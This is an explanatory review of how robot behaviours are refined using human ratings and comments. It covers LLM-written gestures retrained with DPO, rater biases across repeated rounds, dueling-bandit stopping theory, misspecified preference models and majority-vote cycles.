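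Revising a robot's behaviour in response to one person's comments doesn't guarantee that other people will like the result. In one study, a person revised ten behaviours through up to ten rounds of comments on each, and 29 other people rated the behaviours with and without the revisions. The ratings differed significantly for only one behaviour, shaking the head. In a second study, an experimenter used comments to make ten behaviours look more like a professional animator's work. Twenty-three people rated two of the revised behaviours significantly better than the originals and none significantly worse.

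The behaviours probably had little room for improvement, because the researchers had generated each one five or ten times and chosen the best attempt before anyone commented on it. In the first study, the comments also reflected one person's taste, which the raters may not have shared.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *EMOTION*, found a clearer benefit. In their system, GPT-4o wrote each gesture for a humanoid robot as ten successive poses. Each pose was a list of 22 numbers for the position and angle of the hands and the bend of each finger. In a version called EMOTION++, a researcher watched each gesture in simulation and commented until it looked right, for up to five rounds. Gestures took 1.9 rounds on average, and the model took about 21 seconds per revision.

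Twenty-two people from the researchers' organisation then rated videos of ten gestures. Overall, they rated the revised gestures significantly more natural and easier to understand than the originals. Individually, only the fist pump, the jazz hands and the "okay" sign improved significantly.

Comments may have helped more here because about four in five were about hand position. The model could act on a comment such as "make both hands lower" by changing a few numbers. But the two projects also used different robots, gestures and language models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

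In both projects, the raters saw only finished behaviours and had no influence on the revisions. The systems also used language models weaker than current ones, so a team starting now could probably begin with better gestures.

### Five rounds of gestures for Pepper

In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) built on GenEM and EMOTION++ but used feedback from a new group of raters in every round. They had GPT-4.1 write code for gestures that Pepper would make as it spoke. Each line moved one joint to a given angle at a given speed and then paused.

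The robot spoke 50 phrases: ten greetings, ten apologies, ten encouragements such as "Good job, keep it up!", ten explanations and ten phrases about working together. The words stayed the same throughout the study so that only the gestures changed.

In each of five rounds, 50 new people watched 20 videos each, which gave 1,000 judgements a round and 20 for each gesture. They rated how expressive, relevant and fluid each gesture was from 1 to 5, and could add a comment. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers used this feedback to retrain the model on pairs of gestures. They also added a summary of the comments to its prompt, the text it receives before it writes a gesture.

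#### Retraining on pairs

For the retraining, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method raises the probability that a language model will produce the preferred output in each pair and lowers the probability of the other. It needs no separate preference model, because it calculates a score from the change in the language model itself:

R(g) = β ln(p_new(g) / p_old(g))

Here p_old(g) and p_new(g) are the probabilities that the model writes gesture g for a given phrase before and after retraining, and β sets how much a change in probability affects the score. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model so that the formula better predicts the recorded preferences.

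Suppose β is 0.5, and retraining has doubled the preferred gesture's probability and halved the other's. The scores are then 0.35 and −0.35, and the formula predicts that people will choose the preferred gesture 67% of the time. Further training would widen the gap between the scores.

The researchers used average ratings to decide which gesture won each pair, rather than asking raters to compare two gestures directly. They made 1,350 comparisons between gestures in the same category, such as two apologies, and another 150 between rounds.

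Averages of 20 ratings can put two similar gestures in the wrong order. If ratings of the same gesture have a standard deviation of 1 point, and one gesture is really 0.2 points better than another, the worse one will get the higher average about one time in four. DPO in its basic form gives such a pair as much weight as a pair with a large difference in ratings.

Another problem is that each phrase had only one gesture per round, so pairs from the same round compared gestures for different phrases. If a nod during one apology scored higher than a bow during another, training on that pair would favour the nod, even if the bow suited its phrase better than a nod would have.

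#### Putting comments in the prompt

A language model summarised the raters' comments. The researchers added the summary to the prompt for the next round, along with the phrases, the earlier code and the average ratings. By the fifth round, the prompt contained feedback from all four earlier rounds. Adding text to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the researchers could undo this kind of revision by deleting the text.

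#### How the ratings changed

Ratings rose most in the second round, then lost part of that gain before recovering by the fifth. By then, all three ratings were significantly higher than in the first round for every category of phrase. The average relevance rating of the encouragement gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78. Expressiveness improved less, and its largest gain was 0.32 points, for apologies. About half of the final judgements were above 3, the middle of the scale, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

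Some of the rise and fall could come from differences between the groups of raters. If people's personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the averages of two groups of 50 would typically differ by about 0.14 points even for identical gestures. This is far too little to explain the gain of 0.78 for encouragement, but it could account for a small dip. The researchers could have checked by showing some first-round gestures again in each later round.

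The same 50 phrases also appeared in every round, and the prompt included feedback on earlier gestures for those phrases. The gain might therefore be smaller for phrases without earlier feedback.

#### How the gestures changed

In the first round, the robot mostly raised its arms and opened its hands, whatever it was saying. Raters discouraged these arm movements in their comments, and in the second round the model largely stopped using the arms. By the third, it often used a nod instead of a whole-body gesture. In the fourth, the arm movements were slower and more deliberate, and the robot began to bend forward when it apologised. In the fifth, it reused more of its earlier gestures.

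Ratings therefore improved most when the robot started doing less. Raters generally objected less to a missing arm movement than to an unnecessary one. A robot that keeps its arms still can't make jerky or irrelevant movements with them, which may be why relevance and fluidity rose more than expressiveness.

When a team summarises comments between rounds, a complaint about how the robot's arms moved during one greeting could become a general instruction not to use the arms. The team can reduce this risk by keeping each comment attached to the gesture it describes, and by checking whether gestures that nobody complained about have also changed.

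#### Separating the two kinds of feedback

To find out what each kind of feedback contributed, Lee and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. They compared the original and retrained models, each with and without the stored feedback in the prompt.

| Model | Without stored feedback | With stored feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Repetitive arm-raising and open hands | Gestures similar to the full system's and occasionally new ones, but less fluid |
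| Retrained | The same four or five gestures for every category | The full system: more fluid, but with many reused gestures |

The stored feedback raised ratings the most overall, whichever model was used. Retraining seemed to help mainly with relevance and fluidity. Part of the researchers' evidence for this is that the full system beat the original model on both, but the full system also had the stored feedback. Comparing the two models when both have the feedback is a fairer test of retraining. The researchers also describe the original model's gestures as less fluid, which suggests that retraining improved fluidity.

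During retraining, the model's error rate on the pairs of gestures fell from round to round, so it was learning which gestures had scored higher. But when the researchers removed the stored feedback, the same model repeated a handful of gestures, many of them unnatural. So a falling error rate was not enough to show that the robot's gestures were improving.

The way the researchers made the pairs may have contributed to the repetition. If a gesture that scores well for one apology counts as better than the gestures for other apologies, training encourages the model to use it for all of them. People judged each gesture separately and were not asked about variety, so their ratings did not discourage repetition.

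Adding comments to the prompt is the obvious first step for a team with little money, because it is quick and reversible and accounted for most of the improvement here. Retraining may be worth adding if movements remain jerky, but raters should then watch several gestures in a row and judge them as a set. Otherwise the team could mistake a robot that repeats itself for one that has converged on what people want.

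## How repeated asking changes the answers

Ratings can rise from one round to the next because the robot has improved or because the raters have changed. Lee and colleagues recruited 50 new people for each round, so nobody in their fifth round had seen an earlier version. A team that brings the same people back has to allow for how the earlier rounds affected their ratings.

| Cause | Usual effect on the answers | Sign to look for |
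| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty fades | Interest and enjoyment fall | Scores or use drop although the robot hasn't changed |
| Raters get used to the robot | They feel less uneasy and let it do more | They let the same robot come closer |
| Order and contrast | A version looks better after a bad one and worse after a good one | The same version scores differently depending on what came before it |
| Fatigue | Answers become careless, so differences look smaller | Choices get faster and less consistent late in a session |
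| Wish to please the experimenter | Raters favour whatever they think the experimenter made | The preference weakens when somebody else asks |
| Expecting improvement | Raters favour whatever they think is newer | The same version scores higher when the team calls it new |

### Novelty and how it fades

People often pay more attention to a robot and enjoy it more when it is new, so the opinions they give on the first day partly reflect curiosity.

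The most detailed evidence on how this fades comes from chat models, not robots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to one of five versions of a language model and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were "relationship-seeking" (they joked, showed warmth and claimed to have feelings), while others were cold and formal. Each person kept the same version all month, so changes in the ratings did not come from revisions to the model.

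After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. So only about half of the change came from people tiring of the warmth, and the rest came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

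The warm versions were still ahead after a month, so a team that chose the more engaging style on the first day would have chosen correctly but overestimated the lasting benefit by a factor of almost three. If the initial lead had been smaller, the choice could have been wrong. At the same rates, a lead of 5 points would have disappeared after about 14 more conversations.

Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions, and this did not change over the month. First impressions may therefore be more reliable for usefulness than for enjoyment. But helpfulness ratings did fall over time when people talked about personal problems rather than politics. As the month went on, people also reported more sadness at the end of each week's conversations, especially with the warm versions, even though they found those versions less engaging than before. Asking only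 about enjoyment would miss this growing attachment.

The exact figures don't apply to robots. A robot takes up space in a home and moves around it, which could make its appeal fade faster or more slowly. But many social robots also joke or act pleased to see their owners, and owners could tire of this in the same way. The study also shows that the appeal of two versions can change at different rates, so a team can't correct first impressions for novelty by subtracting a fixed amount.

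A person's answers to different questions about a robot can also change in different directions over repeated sessions. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (Du, Grannen and colleagues, 2026), one man trained five times with Snoopie, a four-legged robot that set his running pace. His rating of how fun it was dipped after the first session, but he became slightly more willing to use it again.

Repeated sessions can change what people do as well as what they say. Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, had 66 people play a guessing game with a small desktop robot in two sessions a week apart. After each game, the robot asked them to stand up and walk around during a five-minute break. In the second session they were active for 59 seconds less on average, and the number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. The researchers suggest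 that the novelty had worn off, or that people felt less need to be polite to a robot they already knew, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The robot told half the participants that moving would make it happy and the other half that moving was good for their health. The first group was active for 49 seconds longer in the first session and 50 seconds longer in the second. Both groups were active for about a minute less in the second session, but the gap between them barely changed, unlike the gap between the warm and cold chat models. The difference between the two appeals was not statistically significant among these 66 people, though it was in a larger sample of first sessions.

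Participants' attachment to the robot fell from 4.33 to 4.04 on a seven-point scale, but their ratings on a slider from "complete stranger" to "close friend" rose from 48 to 53 out of 100. The researchers tested only for increases, but their figures imply that the fall in attachment was also statistically significant. A team could have concluded that the relationship was weakening or deepening, depending on which question it asked.

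*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) reports on a talking coffee robot used outside the laboratory, in a university building, covering 12 days and 148 orders from 108 customers. The robot answered a median of 6 remarks per order on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. In half of the return visits, it answered none.

Fading novelty is one of several possible explanations. Three customers made 22 of the 40 return visits, so the figure may mostly reflect their habits. The robot was chatty on some days and terse on others, and it was terse throughout the third week. When terse, it started no conversations and ignored remarks that didn't seem meant for it, so later visits would have contained fewer answered remarks anyway. It also failed to recognise returning customers on 24 of the 40 visits, and being greeted as strangers may have discouraged them from talking. The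 researchers did not report whether customers' ratings changed. These customers were still coming back for coffee, so their silence doesn't show that they had come to dislike the robot.

### Getting used to the robot

Familiarity can also make people more tolerant. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, had 12 people spend eight sessions of about an hour with a robot over five weeks. In the first, second and fifth weeks, the robot approached them in the same way each time, and they pressed a button when it had come close enough. The average distance was 565 millimetres in the first week, 570 in the second and 514 in the fifth.

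This 5-centimetre change fell just short of statistical significance, but it could matter in an evaluation cycle, since the designers in the remote control example moved the stopping distance by only 15 centimetres. If their panel later preferred a shorter distance, they might think they had set it wrongly in the second round, even though the raters had only got used to the robot. Two rounds a week apart would not have revealed the drift, because it appeared only after several more sessions.

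Koay and colleagues also concluded that familiarity reduced the effects of the robot's appearance and direction of approach. In the first week, people let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanlike ones, and let robots come closer from the side than from the front. These differences were significant among the 33 people who took part that week, but not among the 12 who continued. Differences are harder to detect in a smaller group, so this is weak evidence that the effects had faded.

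Raters may also start with expectations that they correct after first meeting the robot. In *From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in Canada remotely controlled two robots, one in the same room and one in Japan, to move a bottle 40 centimetres. They filled in the RoSAS questionnaire before using either robot and after using each one. Discomfort ratings were significantly lower after the first robot than before it, and warmth ratings were significantly lower at the end than at the start. The researchers alternated which robot came first, so the order of the robots probably doesn't explain these changes.

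Neither robot was doing a social job, and moving a bottle gave people little reason to see either as warm. People's first answers could only describe what they expected. A team that used such answers as its baseline could credit its design with reducing discomfort, even though meeting almost any harmless robot might have done the same. A baseline taken after a first meeting would be better, but unease doesn't always keep falling after that. On a separate question about safety, participants' concern rose from 2.21 to 2.96 out of 7 between the first robot and the second.

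Some changes come from learning, and a team shouldn't try to remove them. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues had six blind people walk through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot for about an hour a week over three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask people to move or help. Three participants used the robot for most requests from the start. The other three used it for 0%, 0% and 20% of requests in the first week, and 13%, 55% and 100% in the third. Participants also agreed significantly more over time that it was better for the robot to do the asking.

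Several participants said that the robot's voice carried better than their own in a noisy crowd, which they could find out only by using it. One also learned that the robot was looking for a way through when it shuffled backwards and forwards. A first-time rater might call this movement hesitant and ask the designers to remove it, but an experienced user takes it as a sign to wait.

The study had only six participants, and the crowds and routes differed between weeks. In the second and third weeks, the researchers also reminded people of their earlier answers and asked whether their views had changed, which could encourage some to stay consistent and others to report a change. Participants' ratings on RoSAS, which measures general impressions of the robot, rose and fell without a clear trend, partly because of events such as a larger crowd. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much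 people's preferences about using the robot had changed.

### Order, contrast and fatigue

People judge a behaviour partly against the last one they saw. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes people who returned to a coffee robot that sometimes made mistakes. About 43% of returning users reacted, for example by smiling or giving a thumbs up, when the robot got something right that it had got wrong before. The paper's percentages would fit a group as small as seven, so the exact share means little. But the reaction is still a problem for a panel, because people who remember a clumsy first version may praise a second one that is only adequate.

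Comparing versions can also make faults more noticeable. Xu, van der Horst and colleagues discuss an earlier video study in which viewers saw a robot try several ways of persuading people. The viewers found appeals to the robot's feelings more threatening than health advice. In the live experiment, each person experienced only one kind of appeal, and people found the two about equally unthreatening. The researchers think seeing the approaches side by side had made the difference more noticeable, although meeting a real robot may also have affected the results. Comparison helps find small differences, but an owner will normally live with one version and may never notice them.

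Fatigue makes people's choices less reliable. If a rater's error rate rises from one in ten to two in ten, the preferred version of a behaviour will win eight comparisons in ten instead of nine, so the team may think the two versions have become more alike.

There is little direct evidence of how quickly this happens with robots. Capy and colleagues found that mental demand was about 15% higher in the second session than in the first, though overall workload did not change. They suggested that longer use might tire people, but they compared six kinds of workload by session, robot and order, and with that many comparisons about one would come out significant by chance.

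*Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a questionnaire in which people report how tired they became over the trials and whether they changed their own behaviour. These questions take almost no effort to add, but tired people may not notice or admit that their answers are getting worse. A team can check for this by showing the same pair of behaviours early and late in a session and seeing whether choices become less consistent.

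### Pleasing the experimenter and expecting improvement

Raters often want the study to succeed, particularly if they like the person running it. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In one experiment, an interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and said that one used her new video player. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that phone as the other. When a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, they were about 5 times as likely to prefer her phone, and they still preferred it when the researchers had made its video obviously worse.

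A preference model would treat this courtesy as a real preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 means a score difference of 0.9, nearly as large as the effect of the greeting in the example about speed. The bias may be even stronger in an evaluation cycle, because panel members get to know the designers and see how much work they have put in. University students in Bangalore responded similarly to the local and foreign interviewers, so the effect of status probably depends on who is asking whom.

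Raters may also prefer a revised version because they know it is newer. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour, but the researchers called one "old" and the other "new". Depending on the product, up to 77% of people preferred the "new" one. Raters who are told which robot is the revision could therefore prefer it by about three to one even if it is no better.

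Measuring performance instead of opinion helps, but doesn't remove the problem. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI system was adjusting word puzzles to suit them answered subjective questions differently from others but made about as many errors. In the study by Ma and colleagues, though, people missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

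Telling people to expect little may not help either. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system even after researchers told them it would work badly. None of these experiments used robots, but they suggest that hiding which version is new is safer than asking raters to ignore it.

### Keeping one panel or recruiting new people

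The difference between two rounds combines two things:

change in average rating = improvement in the robot + change in the raters

When the same panel answers in every round, exposure in earlier rounds can affect later answers, but it doesn't matter if some people are generous and others are strict. Using a fresh cohort each round avoids earlier exposure, but one group may happen to be more generous than another.

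Adding raters reduces the chance differences between fresh groups, but not the change in a panel's answers caused by repeated asking. The typical chance difference between two fresh groups shrinks with the square root of their size, so the 0.14 points estimated for Lee and colleagues' groups of 50 would fall to 0.07 with groups of 200. If each further round makes a panel 0.1 points more positive, four more rounds will add 0.4 points whether the panel has 50 members or 5,000.

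People also drop out of panels, and those who dislike the robot have more reason to leave. Suppose nine of twelve raters give it a 4 and the other three give it a 2, for an average of 3.5. If those three drop out, the average rises to 4 although nobody has changed their mind. A team can avoid this error by comparing only people who answered in both rounds, but it still won't know what the others would have thought of the new version. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of their participants to the end, and retention did not differ noticeably between versions. At RoboCafé, where nobody had agreed to return, only 15 of 108 customers ordered more than once.

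Testing new people in every round cannot show which effects last or which appear only with repeated use. Kirk and colleagues also had a group of 1,506 people who used the model only once. At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and the odds that they did so were twice as high after a month as after one session. The degree of warmth affected who said goodbye, but only in the month-long group. The researchers did not assign people randomly to the two groups, so other differences may have contributed, but a study that asked new people in every round could have missed this effect.

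The choice between a fresh cohort and a returning panel depends on how often the intended users will meet the robot. Most visitors will meet a museum guide robot only once, so their curiosity is part of the experience the team is designing, and a fresh cohort is the right group to ask. A companion robot's owner will soon know it better than any new rater could, so a panel's familiarity with the robot is an advantage, as long as the team doesn't mistake the effects of familiarity for those of a revision.

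A team can also keep a panel and add some new people to each round. If both groups rate the same version and the panel scores it 0.3 points higher, exposure may explain the gap. But the people who stayed on the panel may also have liked robots more to begin with. To check this, the team should compare the newcomers' answers with those the panel gave in its first round, allowing for any changes to the robot's behaviour since then.

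### Reducing the distortions

A hidden repeat is an old version that the team shows again without saying so. Suppose a panel rates the original robot 3.2 in the first round. In the fourth round, it rates the original 3.5 and the latest version 4.0. The apparent gain is 0.8 points, but the panel now rates the original 0.3 points higher, so a better estimate of the improvement is 0.5 points.

This correction assumes that exposure affects both versions equally. That was roughly true of the two appeals for people to stand up, but not of the warm and cold chat models. Raters may also recognise an old version by a memorable fault. The team should average the repeats over many people, because one person's answer can change for no clear reason. When *InterSocialBench* repeated a scenario, more than half of the first choices changed.

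Balancing the order means half of the raters see the old version first and half see the new one first. If people simply give a higher score to whatever comes second, the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the old version makes a mistake, because only people who saw that mistake first can be relieved when the new version avoids it. The team can check for this by using only each person's rating of the first version they saw, but the old and new versions are then rated by different people. Balancing also can't remove the effects of earlier rounds, since every panel member saw the first version before the later ones existed.

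To keep raters blind to the version, the team can give each version a neutral code and have someone other than the designers run the sessions, preferably someone who doesn't know which version is which. If the team uses hidden repeats, it can truthfully tell raters that some of the behaviours are old. Blinding works well for a small change in distance, but people will probably notice if a robot that used to wave its arms now only nods. The team can check how well the blinding worked by asking raters at the end which version they think is newest.

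Some researchers hide the purpose of the whole study. Xu, van der Horst and colleagues told participants the study measured physical responses to a game, so that they wouldn't change their behaviour during the break. The researchers explained the real purpose after the second session. Once a team has done this, it can't use the same story with those people again.

Breaks and shorter sessions should help with fatigue, but a break doesn't restore a robot's novelty. People who met the desktop robot again after a week away were still less willing to stand up. A long gap also gives raters time to forget details, or to meet other robots that change their standards.

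A delayed final round is the most direct way to find out whether people still like a behaviour after living with it. The team should randomly assign some people to the old version and others to the new one, leave both versions unchanged for several weeks, and then ask everyone again. Without the group using the old version, the team can't tell whether a change in the ratings came from the new behaviour or from living with a robot at all. It is hard to know how long to wait. The preferred distances in *Living with Robots* had not changed after one week but were shorter by the fifth week, and ratings of the chat models were still drifting after twenty sessions. These shifts also make it harder to decide when to stop revising.

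## Knowing when to stop

The remote control robot's designers would do better to stop at convergence, the point after which further rounds no longer change what they are tracking, than to keep testing until they run out of money. After settling on 0.95 metres, they could still compare 0.9 with 1.0 metres, then 0.93 with 0.97, and so on. But the point of convergence depends on what they track, which could be the estimate of what people want, the robot's behaviour, the ratings, or how far the raters agree. These can settle at different times, and some may never settle.

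### How one thing can settle while another keeps changing

Suppose a robot can approach at 0.4 or 0.8 metres per second, with or without a greeting. Once the user's answers have shown that they dislike speed and like greetings, the robot will approach slowly with a greeting, whether the weight on speed is −1 or −5. More questions could narrow down the weight but wouldn't change what the robot does. For this reason, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues chose queries that help to distinguish between behaviours, not between weights, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024). Their method did better than ordinary information gain in tests that included an assistive robot.

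Ratings can keep changing after the behaviour has stopped changing, as they did for the chat models whose novelty wore off over a month. The average can also stay the same while raters increasingly disagree. If five raters give a gesture a 3 and five give it a 4, the average is 3.5. It is still 3.5 if the next version gets five 5s and five 2s.

Ratings can also rise while another measure of quality stays flat. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people guide software that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. People's ratings of the summaries rose slightly but significantly over the rounds, while the summaries' overlap with one written by a person, a common measure of quality, did not change significantly. The summaries did get shorter, which participants had been told to aim for,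 so the ratings may have reflected something the overlap scores didn't measure. People may also have become more generous, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### What theory guarantees

In the "dueling bandit" problem, a learning program repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list, and someone says which they prefer. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the methods for this problem and what researchers have proved about them.

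Most of the proofs concern regret, which measures how much worse the options shown are than the best one:

regret of one comparison = (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 2

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the best option's chances of beating the first and second options shown, each minus one half. Suppose 0.95 metres is the best distance, and it beats 0.8 metres 60% of the time and 1.1 metres 70% of the time. Comparing 0.8 with 1.1 then has a regret of (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. Comparing 0.95 with itself has zero regret, which is mathematically equivalent to stopping.

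One method, interleaved filtering, compares a current champion with every other option and drops those that clearly lose. If an option clearly beats the champion, it takes the champion's place. With K options and T comparisons, the expected total regret is at most

C × (K / Δ) × log T

where C is a constant and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best option beats another. The logarithm grows so slowly that the limit rises as much between the 100th and 1,000th comparisons as between the 1,000th and 10,000th. The average regret per comparison therefore approaches zero.

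This doesn't tell a team how many rounds to run, because the constant can be large and the team doesn't know Δ. A common test is to wait until a confidence interval for an option's share of wins lies entirely above one half. The number of comparisons this takes depends heavily on the margin. At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding bound, a standard formula, gives about 46 comparisons if the better option wins 70% of the time and about 740 if it wins 55% of the time. A team that checks the interval after every answer would need more comparisons.

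A team can save effort by accepting a version that is nearly the best, such as one that the best version would beat no more than 55% of the time. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a method that works like a knockout tournament. With this method, lowering the limit from 55% to 52.5% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

All these results concern a fixed list of options. In an evaluation cycle, designers keep inventing new versions, and they cannot use a regret bound to predict whether the next one will be better than everything on the list.

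Guarantees for robots that choose their own queries are also limited. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give convergence guarantees for methods that choose several questions at a time. But Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that an earlier guarantee for choosing one question at a time does little to guarantee learning. It covers how much of the range of possible weights the answers appear to rule out, which is the flawed measure used by the older method that favoured identical behaviours.

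Bıyık and colleagues add that information gain has no comparable guarantee. One question can become more useful after the person has answered another, so picking the best question at each step may not produce the best series. Dennler and colleagues say that information gain leads to bounded regret, but Bıyık and colleagues explain why the usual proof fails, so a team shouldn't count on such a bound.

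Bıyık and colleagues proved that a rule for when to stop is optimal for a given cost. Designers give each question a cost in the same units as information, and the robot stops when no question would provide more information than its cost. In the earlier example of a user who prefers either slow or fast approaches, the first question gains 0.16 bits. If the user keeps choosing the slower approach, the next three gain 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03 bits. If the robot can only repeat this question, it would stop after two answers at a cost of 0.1 bits, three at 0.05 and four at 0.02. To set the cost, designers have to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

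### When people's preferences change

The basic guarantees assume that each option's chance of winning stays the same. *ANACONDA* (2022) points out that if preferences change, comparing a robot with one fixed best option soon becomes meaningless, because no option stays best. Researchers instead compare each choice with the best option at that time.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proves an upper bound on dynamic regret that grows roughly with √(SKT), where S is the number of changes in preference, K the number of options and T the number of comparisons. Dividing by T gives a bound of roughly √(SK/T) on the average regret per comparison. If preferences change only a few times, this bound falls towards zero as T grows. If they change once every 50 comparisons, S grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average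 stays constant.

*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) shows that preference shifts can cause lasting problems even when none of them counts as significant by the paper's definition. No method can guarantee that the average regret approaches zero in every such case. The proof uses an artificial example in which preferences switch at random between two patterns. Real raters are unlikely to behave like this, but the result shows that small changes can matter if they never stop.

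Slow drift in people's preferences is the more likely problem for a robot team. The people in *Living with Robots* let the robot come about 5 centimetres closer by the fifth week. A team that stopped after two weeks would have had a stable estimate, but it would have been slightly out of date a month later. The team could give recent answers more weight and ask people again after they have lived with the robot.

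### When the model of people's answers is wrong

A preference model also needs to describe how people make mistakes. Suppose a rater picks the wrong behaviour three times in ten, but the software uses an error rate of one in ten. After two matching answers, the software would calculate a 99% probability that the rater prefers the chosen behaviour, when the correct figure is 84%. The same behaviour would rank first either way, but the software could stop collecting answers too soon.

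How much a wrong model of a person distorts the estimate of their preference depends on the kind of error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when software learns from demonstrations, a tiny error in the model can, in theory, produce a huge error in the estimate. But they had to construct the case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the moments the software observed.

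They also proved a more encouraging result under a milder assumption, which is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more never makes them choose vanilla. The expected squared error in the estimate is then at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model helps. Their tests with simulated people and real demonstrations supported this.

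Misunderstanding what someone is trying to do is more serious. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they headed for a nearby reward without noticing another further away. Software that assumed they had considered both would misjudge how much they valued each.

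Software can also be wrong about which options someone had. If an owner can't reach the robot to pull it closer, but the software assumes they can, it will treat their inaction as approval of the distance. In the worst case described in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), this kind of mistake leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

### When the model leaves out something people care about

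More answers can make a robot worse if its features omit something important. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this with 500 simulated people teaching a robot arm. They cared about the arm's distance from a bowl and a ball, and its height above a table. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference questions.

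The software learned well when it had all three features. When the researchers removed one, the robot's movements got worse as it received more answers, because the software attributed every choice to the remaining two. A method that learned without predefined features did better when one was missing, but worse when all three were available.

The software may also assign high confidence to the wrong explanation. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a person who taught a robot arm to stay away from their body. The software had no feature for distance from people, but it had one for distance from a laptop. In some positions, moving away from the person also meant moving away from the laptop, so the software learned to avoid the laptop. More demonstrations of this kind increased its confidence in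 that explanation.

When no available feature fitted the demonstrations, the software assigned low confidence to every explanation. So if the estimate stays uncertain after many answers, or fits the answers badly, the team should ask people to explain their choices before collecting more. But high confidence doesn't show that the features are right, and moving the laptop and asking again would be a better test.

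### When majority choices go in circles

A cycle of revisions may never end, even if people's preferences are stable and their answers are perfect. Suppose three people judge three versions of a hallway robot. Version A stops to let people pass, B keeps to one side, and C slows down and announces itself. Ana ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cleo ranks them C, A, B.

The team starts with B. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, so the team switches to A. Ben and Cleo prefer C to A, so it switches to C. Ana and Ben prefer B to C, so it returns to B. Two of the three people support each switch, so each one looks like an improvement, and a team that always adopts the majority's choice will never stop. Asking more questions won't help, because the team already knows everyone's full ranking.

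A cycle can't occur if the versions differ only in distance and each person likes a version less the further it is from their ideal distance. Cycles are possible here because the versions differ in several ways. The team can detect one by comparing each new version with all the earlier ones, not just the one just before it.

A version that beats every other one in head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner, and many dueling bandit methods assume that one exists. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites a web search dataset without one. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) notes that when there is a Condorcet winner, a cycle among the other versions does no harm. Some methods also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Every problem the 2013 paper tested violated this assumption.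 These tests compared ways of ranking search results, so they don't show how often people's choices between robots form cycles.

One option is to average each version's results against the others. This average, called the Borda score, is the version's chance of beating another version picked at random. There is always a highest score, though versions may tie for it. In the hallway example, each version wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, so all three score one half. The team then at least knows that it can stop switching.

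However, the scores depend on which versions the team includes. Suppose the designers add a slightly clumsier copy of A, which everyone ranks just below A. A's score rises to 0.67, while C gets 0.56 and B gets 0.44. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three. Average ratings avoid this problem if people rate each version on its own, but then the result depends on how each person uses the scale.

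The team could also offer more than one version. With a single version, somebody always gets the one they like least. If the team offers both A and C, Ana and Cleo get their favourites and Ben gets his second choice. Dennler and colleagues cite earlier work in which sorting users into groups helped robots assist with assembly more efficiently. Separate versions make most sense when the groups are large and the team can either identify a new user's group or let people choose.

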